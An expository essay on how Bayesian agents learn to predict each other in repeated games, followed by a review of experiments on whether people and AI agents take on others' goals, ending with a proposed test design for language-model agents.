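A grain of truth is enough because it limits how often Bob can surprise Ann. Suppose Bob's strategy is deterministic and Ann's prior gives it a probability of 1/1000. Whenever he makes a move she gave a probability of ½ or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of his true strategy. His other moves never lower it. Since it can't exceed 1, Ann can have at most nine such surprises in the infinite game. With a grain of one in a million, the limit is 19. The argument doesn't restrict how Bob's moves depend on the past, so his strategy can include learning about Ann.

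Ann's payoffs stay the same throughout. Only her policy, the rule by which she chooses actions, responds to what she learns about Bob.

The condition is hard to meet because Bob's real strategy is a best reply to *his* beliefs, and Ann's prior has to include it. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small case that meets it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players consider only strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the other defects, and then defect forever, plus one that defects only after the other does. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other uses, her best reply is also on the list. So both priors contain a grain of truth, and the players either cooperate forever or both end up defecting forever. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, best replies can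 fall outside the list, so the priors are no longer guaranteed to contain a grain of truth.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing best replies doesn't solve the problem. If Bob's best reply is added to Ann's list, her beliefs change, and her own best reply may change too. Her new best reply then has to be added to Bob's list, which may change his best reply, and so on. The players need a fixed point, a list that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that list.

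### Broad priors and evil twins

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that considering many strategies in order to include the opponent's actual one often backfires. If the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense and they maximise their payoffs, each will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not use.

Suppose Ann and Bob repeatedly show heads or tails, with Ann trying to match Bob and Bob trying to differ from Ann. Each believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If both show heads in the first round, each then gives the other a ⅔ chance of showing heads again. Ann's best reply is heads and Bob's is tails, so both forecasts are wrong: the actual probability of heads is 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob. In later rounds, too, each player's best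 reply is one side for certain unless the forecast is exactly ½, and that side depends on the other player's past choices. So neither uses a fixed probability, though each remains sure that the other does. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, remarks that it is as though each were certain of being the more sophisticated player, which is what level-k reasoners assume by design.

The general theorem, as Nachbar states it in the same paper, covers two players who discount the future and observe each other's actions. For a large class of games, including matching pennies, the lists of strategies they consider can't meet three conditions together:

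- Learnability: if the other player used any strategy on the list, one would come to predict the play.
- Consistency: each player has a best reply that is on the other's list.
- Diversity: this is a technical condition, but it holds if both lists are equally rich and neither leaves out simple variants, such as a strategy with heads and tails swapped.

The proof pairs each of Ann's strategies with an "evil twin", a strategy of Bob's that would make hers a mistake if she learned to predict it. In matching pennies, the evil twin of a deterministic strategy always shows the opposite side to Ann's. If she could predict the twin, she would do better to switch. So if her list includes the twin and she can learn to predict everything on her list, her original strategy isn't optimal. Diverse lists contain a twin for every strategy, so no strategy on them is a best reply.

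The 2003 version holds even if players may randomise and only roughly maximise their payoffs. Learning is still possible, but a successful prior has to be partly tailored to how rational opponents behave. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only *optimal* play, not everything on the list. Under that weaker requirement, players can rationally learn equilibrium play in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. For example, if Ann and Bob just want to end up in the same office, neither has a reason to do the opposite of what the other expects.

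### When the other's goal is unknown

Nachbar's theorem holds only for certain priors. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) obtained an impossibility result for all priors and all ways of learning by assuming that the players are unsure of each other's payoffs.

In one version of matching pennies, Ann and Bob play for snacks instead of money. If both show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If the sides differ, she buys him a Coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes any of these snacks. Their tastes never change, so they have unlimited time to learn each other's preferences.

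Suppose a cone is worth 3 to Ann, a shake is worth 1, and buying Bob a snack is worth 0. If Bob shows heads with probability q, Ann's expected payoff is 3q from showing heads and 1 − q from showing tails. She is indifferent only if q is exactly ¼. If a cone were worth 3.1, q would have to be about 0.244.

The following argument applies to players who think only about the current round. If both were certain to show a particular side and both predicted this, the one about to lose would switch. So when both predict well, at least one of them is randomising, which a perfectly rational player does only when exactly indifferent. Ann's forecast of Bob's move depends only on her initial beliefs and the record. After any number of rounds there are only finitely many possible records, so there are only finitely many forecasts she could have made. If chance drew her liking for cones from a continuous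 range, the probability that it exactly balances any of those forecasts is zero. The same holds for Bob, so with probability one neither randomises and at least one of them is predicting badly.

The economist James Jordan used this kind of argument for short-sighted players. Foster and Young extend it to players with any degree of foresight, who might detect complicated patterns or reward each other for being predictable. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to use all their actions with positive probability. Each player's payoffs include small random amounts that are drawn once from a continuous distribution and known only to that player. If both players are perfectly rational and learn only from observed actions, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

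The problem depends on the players not knowing each other's goals. If Bob knew Ann's payoffs, he could calculate his equilibrium probability of ¼, and she could expect him to use it. Without that knowledge, he has to match this number exactly while learning about it only from her choices, each of which reveals at most which side she preferred. His forecasts may be right on average across all the payoffs she might have had and still be wrong for the ones she has. An outside observer may not notice the failure. For example, when players simply best-reply to each other's past frequencies, their average play approaches the equilibrium in the long run, though they never learn to predict each other's next move.

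Here, too, Bob's uncertainty about what Ann wants affects only how he plays; it doesn't make him want her to have a milk shake. The theorem also relies on players maximising perfectly, so it doesn't cover a player who tosses a coin whenever two options are nearly equal.

### A device that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues escape from these difficulties with a *reflective oracle*, an idea that Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it might be unable to compute. A reflective oracle takes questions of one form:

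Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?

T may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Some programs run forever without producing output, in which case the oracle may assign the missing probability to either output.

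The oracle has to randomise because of programs that behave like Bob with his copied predictor. Suppose a program T asks the oracle whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, T would always output 0, and if it always answered no, T would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle says yes with probability r, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. The oracle should then always say yes if r is below ½ and always say no if r is above ½, so neither case is consistent. Only r = ½ works, because T then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, where any mix of answers is allowed.

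We can graph the required probability of a yes against the proposed r. The required probability is 1 until r reaches ½ and 0 after that. Randomising is allowed at r = ½, so a vertical line connects the two levels there. This line crosses the diagonal, where the proposed and required values are equal, at ½. Without it, the graph would jump over the diagonal.

The proof that reflective oracles exist handles every question at once. It treats a proposed oracle as a table that gives each possible question a probability of yes. The table determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which tables would have been correct. A reflective oracle is a table that is correct for the behaviour it produces, so it is a fixed point. The proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the original of which John Nash used to show that games have equilibria.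 This version requires the permitted answers to each question to form an unbroken range and not to jump as the table changes gradually. Both conditions hold because the oracle can randomise in borderline cases.

### A class that contains its own best players

Leike and colleagues consider every environment that a program with access to coin tosses and the oracle can generate. This class includes every computable environment. Ann's environment is the game together with the other players, including Bob. They then show, in two steps, that the class also includes the Bayesian agents who have priors over it.

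1. Ann's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of all the programs. A program with the oracle can produce this average, since the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that never finish. So her forecasts belong to the class.
2. Ann has to choose the better of two actions. Suppose heads is worth 0.6 to her and tails 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. She constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether this is more than ½. If the answer is yes, she shows heads, and otherwise tails.

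The agent can't always compare two actions by calculating their values. If the values were equal, she could compute decimal places forever without finding that out. The oracle gives her an answer even then, possibly a random one, and either answer is fine because the actions are equally good. This randomness also supplies the coin toss that was missing from matching pennies.

Ann and Bob can therefore both be Bayesian agents of this kind, each with a grain of truth about the other. Ordinarily, a Bayesian agent has to be more powerful than anything it considers possible. Here, however, the environment may contain other Bayesian agents of equal power, as Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also notes.

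A grain of truth isn't always enough for players to approach a Nash equilibrium if they don't know what game they are playing. Suppose Ann repeats heads, heads, tails, and Bob always shows heads. Ann wins two thirds of the rounds and Bob wins the rest. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But if both start out believing that any change to their routine will very probably lead to zero reward forever, neither will risk one, so neither finds out that the belief is wrong. Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. Agents that do this explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable multi-agent environment.

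The oracle isn't computable. If it were, then instead of asking the oracle, the contrary program could calculate its probability of saying yes and do the opposite without any randomness. But Leike and colleagues prove that one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. The program fills in answers to the first few questions, tests them by running the programs for a limited time, and goes back to change them when it finds a contradiction. Each answer eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has. If Ann has to show her coin at seven o'clock, she has to act on a guess that may still change.

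### Known games and a shared oracle

The 2016 paper dealt mainly with unknown games. It stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result followed for known games, but didn't prove that their conditions held. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They construct a strategy that can represent Ann's uncertainty about Bob because, for each strategy in the class, it gives every course of play at least a fixed fraction of the probability that strategy gives it. Players who use it as their prior and maximise their payoffs come to play close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about future rounds, they eventually show each side about half the time. The players needn't know that the others are Bayesian, an assumption the 2016 paper treated as necessary.

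This doesn't contradict the impossibility results. Nachbar's theorem, in the form Wyeth and colleagues discuss, also requires a class of strategies in which every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart that always picks actions the randomised one gives a reasonable probability. Their class doesn't meet this condition because it contains a strategy that goes through a list of all programs and in each round does the opposite of what the next program would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class therefore differs from it in at least one round.

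Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to the new result, which requires computable payoffs. Computable numbers are countable, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range is almost certainly not computable. The argument that exact indifference has probability zero also fails, because the oracle's choices about programs that never finish can shift Ann's forecasts until two actions are worth exactly the same to her. The theorem therefore still holds for players who can learn only from each other's actions.

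Ann never uses Bob's payoffs here. Wyeth and colleagues point out that knowing them wouldn't help her, because she doesn't assume that he acts optimally. If Bob wants the door open, she can predict what he will do without representing him as wanting anything. She would care about him only if somebody had written that into her rewards beforehand, and even then, learning about him would change only her policy.

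The most doubtful assumption is that all players consult the *same* reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they can answer borderline questions differently. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify for people in general, but speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### Predicting oneself along with the other

It is more natural for an agent to share an oracle with itself than with other agents. Wyeth and colleagues also study an agent that predicts its future actions from a model of its own behaviour instead of planning them, much as people make plans without knowing which ones they will keep. They show that their class contains such an agent.

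Meulemans and colleagues build a multi-agent theory on this idea. A standard Bayesian Ann treats her policy as separate from the world she is learning about. An *embedded* Ann has hypotheses about whole universes that include her, and she predicts her own actions along with everything else. Her actions can then be evidence about what Bob will do.

Take the prisoner's dilemma in which each player either raises their own payoff by 1 or the other's by 3. Suppose Ann gives probability s to Bob's choosing exactly as she does because he runs the same program. Otherwise he is generous half the time, whatever she does. Her expected payoffs are

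generous: 3 × (s + (1 − s)/2) = 1.5 + 1.5s
selfish: 1 + 3 × (1 − s)/2 = 2.5 − 1.5s.

Being generous is better if s is above ⅓. At s = ½, being generous is worth 2.25 and being selfish is worth 1.75. If Ann treats her choice as independent of Bob's, she uses the same probability that he will be generous for both of her choices, so being selfish always looks better by 1.

This is a long-standing dispute in decision theory. *Evidential* decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, while *causal* decision theory counts only what the action brings about. A causal theorist objects that Ann's choice doesn't affect Bob's, even if he is her exact copy, and that she gains 1 by being selfish whatever he does. An evidential theorist replies that if he is her copy, they never choose differently. Meulemans and colleagues take the evidential side for embedded agents.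 Their theorems describe how agents who reason this way behave, and a causal theorist can accept the theorems without agreeing that this reasoning is rational.

Ann's value for s could come from knowing that she and Bob are copies of one AI model, or that they learned to solve the same problem. It could also come from her prior, if that prior favours universes with shorter descriptions. If Ann's program takes 1,000 bits to write down, adding an unrelated program of the same length to the description takes another 1,000 bits, whereas adding a second copy of Ann's takes only a few. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. That information may still be too little to bring s above ⅓.

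Similarity can also be a handicap. If Ann and Bob have to search different offices for the key and she is certain that he will choose as she does, she expects to gain nothing from either office. They would do better to toss separate coins, which would give each an average of 2.5.

When their beliefs contain a grain of truth, embedded agents approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with the others'. Under further conditions, they approach an equilibrium based on how similar the agents actually are. Unlike FairBot, which needs to read the other program to find a proof, these agents can learn how similar they are from behaviour.

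Ann's goal stays the same even when she cooperates. She is generous because her generosity is evidence that she will receive more. She would be just as generous if somebody threw away Bob's 3 points every time, as long as his choice was still correlated with hers. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' reciprocator, by contrast, values the other player's payoff more as it becomes more confident that the other player is also a reciprocator.

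To provide the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. They present it as an alternative to reflective oracles and prove that it exists. It gives Ann and Bob theory of mind of every order, so neither reasons at a higher order than the other. But no computer can run it exactly, because it has to learn to predict every computable universe. If it were computable, one of those universes would contain a Bob who runs it and always shows the side it gives the lower probability, so it could not learn to predict him.

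## Evidence from people and AI agents

In Kalai and Lehrer's account, agents that learn about each other change their policies but keep their goals. Experiments can show whether people and AI systems also adopt each other's goals. To interpret each experiment, we need to know whether modelling another mind changed a prediction, an action or a goal.

### How to detect a change of goal

An experimenter can easily test Ann's predictions by asking her what she thinks Bob will do. Her goals are harder to test, because one action can serve many goals. Suppose Ann has watched Bob struggle with the locked door and is on her way to fetch the key. An experimenter could cancel any reward she expected, or let her learn that Bob no longer wants the door open, and see whether she still fetches the key.

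| Why Ann is fetching the key | She will get nothing in return | Bob loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Bob will carry her ladder in exchange | stops | stops |
| She wants the door open for Bob's sake | continues | stops |
| Watching Bob made her want it open herself | continues | continues |
| She left her umbrella in the room | continues | continues |

If Ann acts for Bob's sake, she has adopted his goal terminally in Castelfranchi's sense. If watching him made her want the door open herself, she has a new goal that no longer depends on his. The experimenter needs a control group who never saw Bob to tell this second case apart from the umbrella case, since people with umbrellas in the room would fetch the key even without seeing him.

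The walk should also be short, or a weak goal won't show. And Ann should have to pursue the goal in a different way than Bob did, because otherwise she may just be copying his movements.

By this standard, the ultimatum game shows only a change of action, because responders may have wanted to repay people in kind all along.

### Picking up a goal from a story

In *Goal Contagion*, Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) proposed that people pick up goals from each other without intending to or noticing. In their first experiment, 83 Dutch students read a short story about Johan, who was planning a holiday with friends. In one version he first worked on a farm, which implied, without stating it, that he wanted money. In the other he first did volunteer work. A message then told the students that they had one more task, clicking on boxes with a mouse, and that they could earn money in a final task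 if enough time was left. Students who were keen to earn money should therefore dismiss the message and finish the clicking quickly.

| | After the volunteering story | After the farm story |
|---|---|---|
| Students with enough money: dismissing the message | 10.2 s | 10.7 s |
| Students with enough money: clicking | 119.9 s | 120.0 s |
| Students short of money: dismissing the message | 11.2 s | 8.1 s |
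| Students short of money: clicking | 122.0 s | 111.0 s |

Students who were short of money were faster after the farm story, by roughly one standard deviation on each measure, but the other students were not. Across all students, neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold.

The other experiments were about casual sex. Heterosexual male students read about Bas, who meets a former college friend in a bar and, in one version, seems to be trying to have sex with her. They then gave feedback on a dull computer task. Students who had read that version wrote more feedback and spent longer on it if the task's designer was called Ellen, but not if the designer was called Edwin. Bas gave nobody any feedback, so the students weren't imitating him. The effect also lasted through five minutes of drawing figures, whereas a concept that a story only brings to mind usually fades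 quickly.

The effect disappeared if Bas was already in a serious relationship. Among 72 men, those who read about an unattached Bas scored 0.51 on a standardised measure of help, compared with −0.24 for those who read a neutral story and −0.26 for those who read about an unfaithful Bas. Readers liked the unfaithful Bas less, but this didn't explain the difference in help.

In another experiment, 52 men read the same stories and then quickly answered whether they wanted to do various things, including making a pass at someone. They said yes to the sexual activities 92% of the time after the story about the unattached Bas, 89% after the neutral story and 63% after the one about the unfaithful Bas. So reading about someone who pursued the goal acceptably didn't make it more attractive. Aarts and colleagues infer that the story made the goal easier to bring to mind. This suggests that the men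 already had the goal and didn't get it from Bas, just as a hungry man who sees a stranger eating a sandwich and buys one too already wanted to eat. The first experiment fits this explanation, since only students who needed money reacted to Johan.

Goal contagion also differs from goal adoption in Castelfranchi's sense. The students wanted money for themselves, not for Johan, just as Ann might want for herself the window seat that Bob wants. Nobody told them that Johan had changed his mind, and they always had the chance to earn money, so the design can't distinguish a new goal from an old one that the story brought to mind.

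### Replications of goal contagion

Later attempts with larger samples often found effects close to zero. For example, *Inspired to Lend a Hand?* (Brohmer, Fauler and colleagues, 2019) tested whether observing somebody helping makes people more helpful. Because of results like these, *Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) pooled 48 effects from experiments with 4,751 participants, measuring each effect by g, the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

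| Experiments | Effects | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 0.30 | 0.21 to 0.40 |
| Published in the usual way | 35 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| Unpublished, or registered reports | 13 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |

In a registered report, reviewers judge a study's plan before anyone collects data, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. The gap between the last two rows suggests that journals published mostly successful studies. Six statistical corrections for this bias gave estimates from −0.12 to 0.33, and Brohmer and colleagues consider about 0.15 likely if the effect is real. With a g of 0.15, a random person who had observed the goal would score higher than a random person who hadn't about 54% of the time. A new study would need at least 1,102 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting such an effect, while the Johan and Bas experiments had between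 48 and 83.

The effect may be small, or selective reporting may have produced all of it. Brohmer and colleagues think the evidence points more to selective reporting. But the published and unpublished results are hard to compare directly, because the unpublished ones came from their own laboratory and some of the experiments in the last row used goals, such as physical activity, that no published study had used. Their two coders also agreed poorly on which effects to count, although the conclusion was the same with either coder's choices.

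They found no condition that reliably made goals more contagious. Contagion did not clearly differ between texts and videos, or between common and unusual goals. They didn't test the two conditions that mattered most in the 2004 experiments, which were whether people needed the money and whether they disapproved of how the other person pursued the goal, so the evidence for those two still comes from small experiments.

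Related effects have also failed to replicate. The five-minute delay came from an earlier study by John Bargh and colleagues, which found that words such as "win" and "succeed" made people try harder, and more so after a delay. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that study, which failed. FORRT's *Is mental effort exertion contagious?* lists a 2025 attempt to show that people work harder mentally when the person beside them does. It failed with 176 participants, and again with 120 in a more demanding version.

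### Infants and children

Some evidence suggests that children infer what an adult is trying to do. Aarts and colleagues describe an experiment by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched an adult try to put a ring over a stick. Some saw her succeed, and others saw her fail every time. When the children were given the ring and the stick, both groups were equally likely to put the ring on. The children who had seen only failures therefore did what she was trying to do, though they had never seen it done.

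The children's behavior looks more like taking up a goal than copying a movement. But they used the same toy in the same place, and toddlers may just put rings on sticks when an adult draws their attention to them. The experiment also doesn't show whether the children wanted the ring on the stick for the adult's sake. A follow-up could test this by having the adult lose interest in the ring and observing whether the child still tries to put it on the stick.

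Psychologists have also asked whether children who do better on theory-of-mind tests help and share more. A correlation alone can't show that understanding others changes what a child wants. Suppose two children both want their friend to be happy, but only one realises that he is looking for a lost toy. That child will help more, although both have the same goal. Helping can also teach children about other people's wishes, so the correlation could arise because helping improves theory of mind.

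A better experiment would teach theory of mind to half the children, chosen at random, and then give all of them a chance to help somebody whose need is obvious. Since every child would understand the need, any extra help from the trained group would have to come from something other than better prediction. That something still might not be a new goal, because the training could have taught them that adults approve of kindness.

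### Planning around another agent

Tests of theory of mind in language models mostly measure a model's predictions about other agents. In *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), a volume of workshop papers, Hieu Minh Nguyen surveys these tests and finds that most just ask the model questions. Researchers have also found representations of other people's beliefs inside language models, and altering these changes how well the models answer questions about false beliefs. Such answers don't show what a model would do for another agent.

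Experiments in which programs act go a step further. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, compared agents with and without theory of mind. Active inference is a theory in which an agent picks actions that lead to outcomes it prefers and that teach it something about the world. It chooses actions with a low *expected free energy*, which for one step is

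G = E[−ln P(o | C)] − E[information gain].

Here o is what the agent will observe, and C is its preferences, written as probabilities. The more the agent prefers an outcome, the higher the probability and the smaller the first term.

The agent with theory of mind keeps two sets of beliefs, its own and those it attributes to the other agent. At each step, it predicts what the other is likely to do given the other's beliefs and preferences, then evaluates its own possible responses. It also considers what both agents would observe and how this would change their beliefs.

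Both tasks take place on a grid of nine squares. In one, a red and a purple agent start at opposite corners and have to swap places. The shortest route for both leads through the centre, and if they collide there, they are stuck for good. Without theory of mind, they collide, but a red agent with theory of mind foresees the purple agent's route and goes around. In the other task, both agents know of the same apple, which only one of them can eat. Without theory of mind, both head for it and one goes hungry. If the red agent has theory of mind, it leaves that apple to the purple agent and finds another.

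The equations show that the red agent's goal hasn't changed, even though its behaviour looks considerate. It uses the purple agent's preferences only to predict what purple will do, and it evaluates its own actions by its own preferences. It would leave the apple just as readily to an enemy who was going to get there first. If it deliberately let the purple agent have an apple it could have eaten itself, that would be evidence of a different goal.

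The comparison also gives theory of mind an advantage, because the agents without it in the collision task expect the other agent to move at random. An agent that had only learned that others take the shortest route might also avoid the collision. Pitliya and colleagues present single illustrative runs without averages, and they give the red agent full knowledge of the purple agent's goals.

### Writing down beliefs about teammates

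Language models can reason about other agents in words when prompted to. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes an experiment in which three agents had to keep the districts of a simulated city healthy by supplying food, medicine and security. Each district uses 10 units of every resource per turn, and its health falls when stocks drop below 20. Each agent takes seven turns.

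In some runs, each agent also had to write down what it expected the others to do. In others, it had to write down its own beliefs about the city, which a logic program checked for contradictions. A third set of runs combined the two, and a fourth used neither.

The effects depended on the model. GPT-4o scored highly in every version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well. Llama 3.1 8B did best when it wrote only about the other agents, and got worse when it also had to write down its own beliefs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model overall, improved with both additions. Stronger models sometimes coordinated better because they predicted their teammates correctly, while weaker ones often predicted wrongly and got in each other's way.

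All five models are several generations old, and Kostka and Chudziak didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. The agents also announced their plans in a shared memory, even in the runs without theory of mind, so they had less to infer about each other than in most of the settings discussed so far. Above all, every version of the prompt gave all the agents the same goal, so the experiment can show whether writing about teammates improves coordination, but not whether an agent comes to care about what its teammates want.

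### Modelling a partner without words

When a language model writes down what it expects its partner to do, it tends to settle on a single guess. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model, Qwen3-8B, to represent its partner's reasoning as ten lists of numbers, called continuous tokens. During training, two copies of the model play together. The method condenses one copy's written reasoning into ten of that copy's internal states, and the other copy learns to produce matching states from its own observations. Training rewards only the match, not the game score. When the model later plays, it first produces its ten tokens and then reasons about its own move.

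Sivakumaran and colleagues compared the resulting model with the untrained one, with the same model prompted to think about its partner, and with a version trained to write out its partner's reasoning. The tasks included cooking together in a shared kitchen, negotiating among six parties, and Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. Another task was Decrypto, a code game in which one player gives clues to a teammate, the decoder, while an interceptor tries to work out the same code.

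| Task | Untrained | Prompted | Trained in words | Continuous tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (average score) | 94.7 | 96.4 | 97.6 | 106.7 |
| Negotiation (deals reached) | 62% | 68% | 64% | 71% |
| Hanabi (points out of 25) | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| Decrypto, as decoder (wins) | 10.4% | 12.8% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Decrypto, as interceptor (wins) | 87.4% | 88.2% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Capturing an opponent (success) | 67% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
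| Escaping an opponent (success) | 75% | 75% | 67% | 92% |

Prompting agents to reason about their partner in words helped little in the kitchen task. In the most cramped layout, it lowered the score from 90.0 to 86.7, though a drop of that size could be chance. Mu and colleagues' agent, which estimates how deeply its partner reasons, averaged 98.9. The capture and escape figures need caution because they come from only 6 and 12 games, respectively, so the fall from 75% to 67% in the escape task is a difference of one game.

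An agent that was told its partner's next action and intention scored an average of 117.7 in the kitchen. The continuous tokens produced about half the improvement that this information did. The partner's ability affected the score much more. When the untrained model cooked with the stronger GPT-5.4 instead of another copy of itself, the average score rose from about 96 to 167. The tokens added another 17 points, although the model had never trained with GPT-5.4.

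Sivakumaran and colleagues also tested the model's predictions directly, using multiple-choice questions with six options each. The tokens raised the model's accuracy from 55% to 64% on its partner's next action and from 53% to 62% on what its partner wanted. Accuracy rose from 42% to 52% on the second-order question of what the partner believed the model was trying to do. The untrained model scored 40% on this question when prompted to think about its partner.

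So the training improved both predictions and actions. It didn't need to change any goals, because the kitchen game gives both cooks the same score. Decrypto is more informative, because players have to help a teammate in one role and defeat opponents in the other. The same tokens improved the model's results in both roles. They provide information that an agent can use to help or hinder somebody, like the inferences of the helpers and hinderers in Ullman and colleagues' maze.

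The negotiation comes closest to a test of concern for others, because each party has its own preferences. With the tokens, the model's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6, and the average score of all parties rose from 54.7 to 59.2. A purely selfish negotiator could produce the same gains by getting better at finding offers that the others will accept. A test that distinguishes concern for others from selfish skill would have to let the model give up some of its own score to benefit another party when its deal is already safe.

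### Could one AI agent take on another's goal?

None of these AI experiments isolates a change of goal, because their designers fixed the goals in advance. To isolate one, researchers could give an agent a task, let it find out that another agent has a different goal, and test whether the first agent starts to pursue that goal too.

Suppose Ann and Bob are language-model agents that share a computer. Ann's instructions are to free up space by deleting old files. She can see from Bob's messages that he wants to keep one of them, and she deletes everything except that file. This looks like goal adoption, but there are other explanations:

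- **Following an instruction.** Ann may have read Bob's message as an order. The experimenter can avoid this by letting her infer his wish from what he does, for example from his making backups of the file.
- **Imitation.** If Bob's messages are full of remarks about sparing the file, Ann may just be continuing the pattern. She should therefore have to protect it in a way that Bob never used or mentioned, such as moving it to another disk.
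- **Role-play.** Language models learn from a great deal of fiction, and the situation may resemble a story about loyal colleagues. The experimenter can keep the facts the same and describe them in duller terms.
- **A reason of her own.** The file may look valuable to anybody. In a control run without Bob, Ann would then spare it as well.

Role-play is the hardest of these to interpret. If having a goal means having a disposition, an agent playing a loyal colleague can really have the colleague's goals, provided the disposition holds widely enough. Ann has the goal of protecting the file if she protects it however the experimenter describes the situation, even if she is also playing a part. But if she protects it only when the prompt reads like a story, it would be misleading to say that she has taken on Bob's goal in general.

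If Ann still protects the file after these checks, the experimenter can tell her that Bob no longer needs it. If she then deletes it, her goal depended on his, as Castelfranchi's definition requires. To test whether she only hoped for a favour in return, the experimenter can instead tell her that Bob still wants the file but will never work with her again.

This kind of experiment is easier with programs than with people. The experimenter can restart Ann from the same point many times, changing only one sentence about Bob. A person who has read about Johan's work on the farm can't then read the other story with a fresh mind, so studies of goal contagion have to compare different people and need large groups to detect a small effect.
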